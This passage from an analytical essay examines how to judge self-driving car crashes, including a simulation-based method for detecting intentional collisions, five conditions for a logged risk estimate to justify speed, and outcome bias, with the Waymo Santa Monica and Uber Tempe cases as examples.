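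Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to find evidence of intentional behaviour. The original crash scored 0.73 and 0.18, too low for a verdict. They then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the averages were 0.84 and 0.50, and they concluded that the car showed evidence of intending the collision. A second policy ended with a quotient of 0.14, which they took as clear evidence against intention. A third policy's quotient stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so they reached no verdict.

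Varying the conditions of a crash is the most useful part, because it distinguishes policies that look the same in a single crash. The conditions probably explain the crash if the car hits the pedestrian only when the road is icy and a truck blocks the view, but not if it also drives almost as badly as possible on a dry road with a clear view.

A car can have a low quotient and still be negligent. Suppose that beside a school, the lowest achievable probability of hitting a child is 0.1%, while a careless car has a probability of 2% and a car that steers at children reaches 90%. The careless car's quotient is 1.9/89.9, or about 0.02, so it shows no sign of intention, yet the car is 20 times as dangerous as it needs to be. Koopman's complaint about the Waymo concerns this kind of negligence, which would hardly affect the quotient.

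The result also depends on which policies the analyst includes in the comparison. In the simulated case, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to compare a car with one that stops for no reason. For Santa Monica, a similar rule could exclude a driver who crawls past the queue before any child is visible. The lowest achievable probability would then rise, and the Waymo would look closer to the best possible driving.

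The method needs an accurate model of the surroundings and of the agent's policy, which nobody has for a real street. The model had about 120,000 states even though the simulated car travelled at no more than 5 metres per second. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't see the agent's beliefs, and therefore claim only incomplete evidence of intention. A log made before the crash can record some of those beliefs. If the simulated car had logged a near-zero chance of a pedestrian behind the truck, its high quotient would point to a perception failure rather than a plan to hit someone.

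### What a justification by numbers requires

Suppose Waymo published a log in which its car had estimated the risk of hitting anyone on that stretch at one in 100,000 at 17 mph. For this number to justify the speed, five conditions would have to hold:

1. The car recorded the estimate at the time. A figure calculated after the crash can't show what the car had to go on when it chose its speed.
2. The estimate was calibrated for situations like this one. Roughly 300,000 comparable passes without a collision would be needed to support a risk below one in 100,000, and quiet streets at midnight wouldn't count.
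3. The estimate drove the action. A risk that the car only logged, while a fixed rule set the speed, wouldn't count.
4. The car compared the right alternatives from the right starting moment. Braking hard may be the best choice once a child is in the road, but the choice that mattered may have been between 17 mph and 12 mph just after the turn.
5. The weights were acceptable. Somebody has to defend how much risk to a child the car accepted for how much time.

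The last condition is easier to discuss with numbers. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 5.5 seconds longer. If slowing down cut the risk of a collision from one in 100,000 to one in 400,000, it would prevent one collision in about 133,000 passes, which together would take about 200 hours longer. Many people would accept that delay to keep a child from being hit, and in Santa Monica the car had no passenger to delay. The figures are invented, but a company with real ones could debate this trade-off with a regulator before a crash.

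The Tempe log explains the crash very well but is a very poor justification of the driving. It meets the condition about timing and, judging by the published description of the software, the one about causing the action. It fails on accuracy because the predicted paths were wrong until the last moments. It also fails on alternatives because, by the time the software treated the situation as an emergency, its own rules had excluded the strongest braking, and for one second they excluded all braking.

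Waymo's published figures support a narrower claim than the one Waymo made. If accurate, they show that the car reacted well after the girl appeared. They don't cover the car's choices before that, and they include no estimate that the car itself made. Waymo may have data that would meet all five conditions, but it has not published them.

### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias is people's tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on luck. Suppose two identical cars pass two identical queues at the same speed, each with a logged risk of one in 100,000, and a child runs out in front of one of them. The decisions were equally good or bad, but only one will lead to an investigation, and the investigators will find it hard to set aside their knowledge that a child ran out.

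A logged estimate helps investigators because the car made it before anyone knew the result. They can ask whether one in 100,000 was a reasonable estimate given what the sensors had detected, and whether the car's speed was acceptable at that risk. They can also put these questions to someone who hasn't been told which car crashed.

Engineers can also use the log to avoid the opposite mistake of excusing a bad decision because it ended well. If a car proceeds despite estimating a 20% risk of hitting a cyclist, and the cyclist swerves away, there will be no crash report, but an engineer can find the estimate by searching the logs. In Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times by the day of the crash. Anyone judging by results could have found that reassuring, but a search for objects whose labels kept changing might have revealed the fault before the crash. The injuries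 in Santa Monica were minor, but their severity doesn't show whether 17 mph was a careful or a reckless speed.

The protection depends on how accurate the estimate is. A car that doesn't account for people it can't see will log a very low risk whenever it passes a row of parked cars. The log will correctly record the estimate the car used. But each time the car hits a child who runs out, it will look blameless, because the low estimate makes the collision look like bad luck. Investigators can detect this error only by comparing many such estimates with how often children run out. To do that, they need logs from uneventful drives as well as from the one that ended in a crash.
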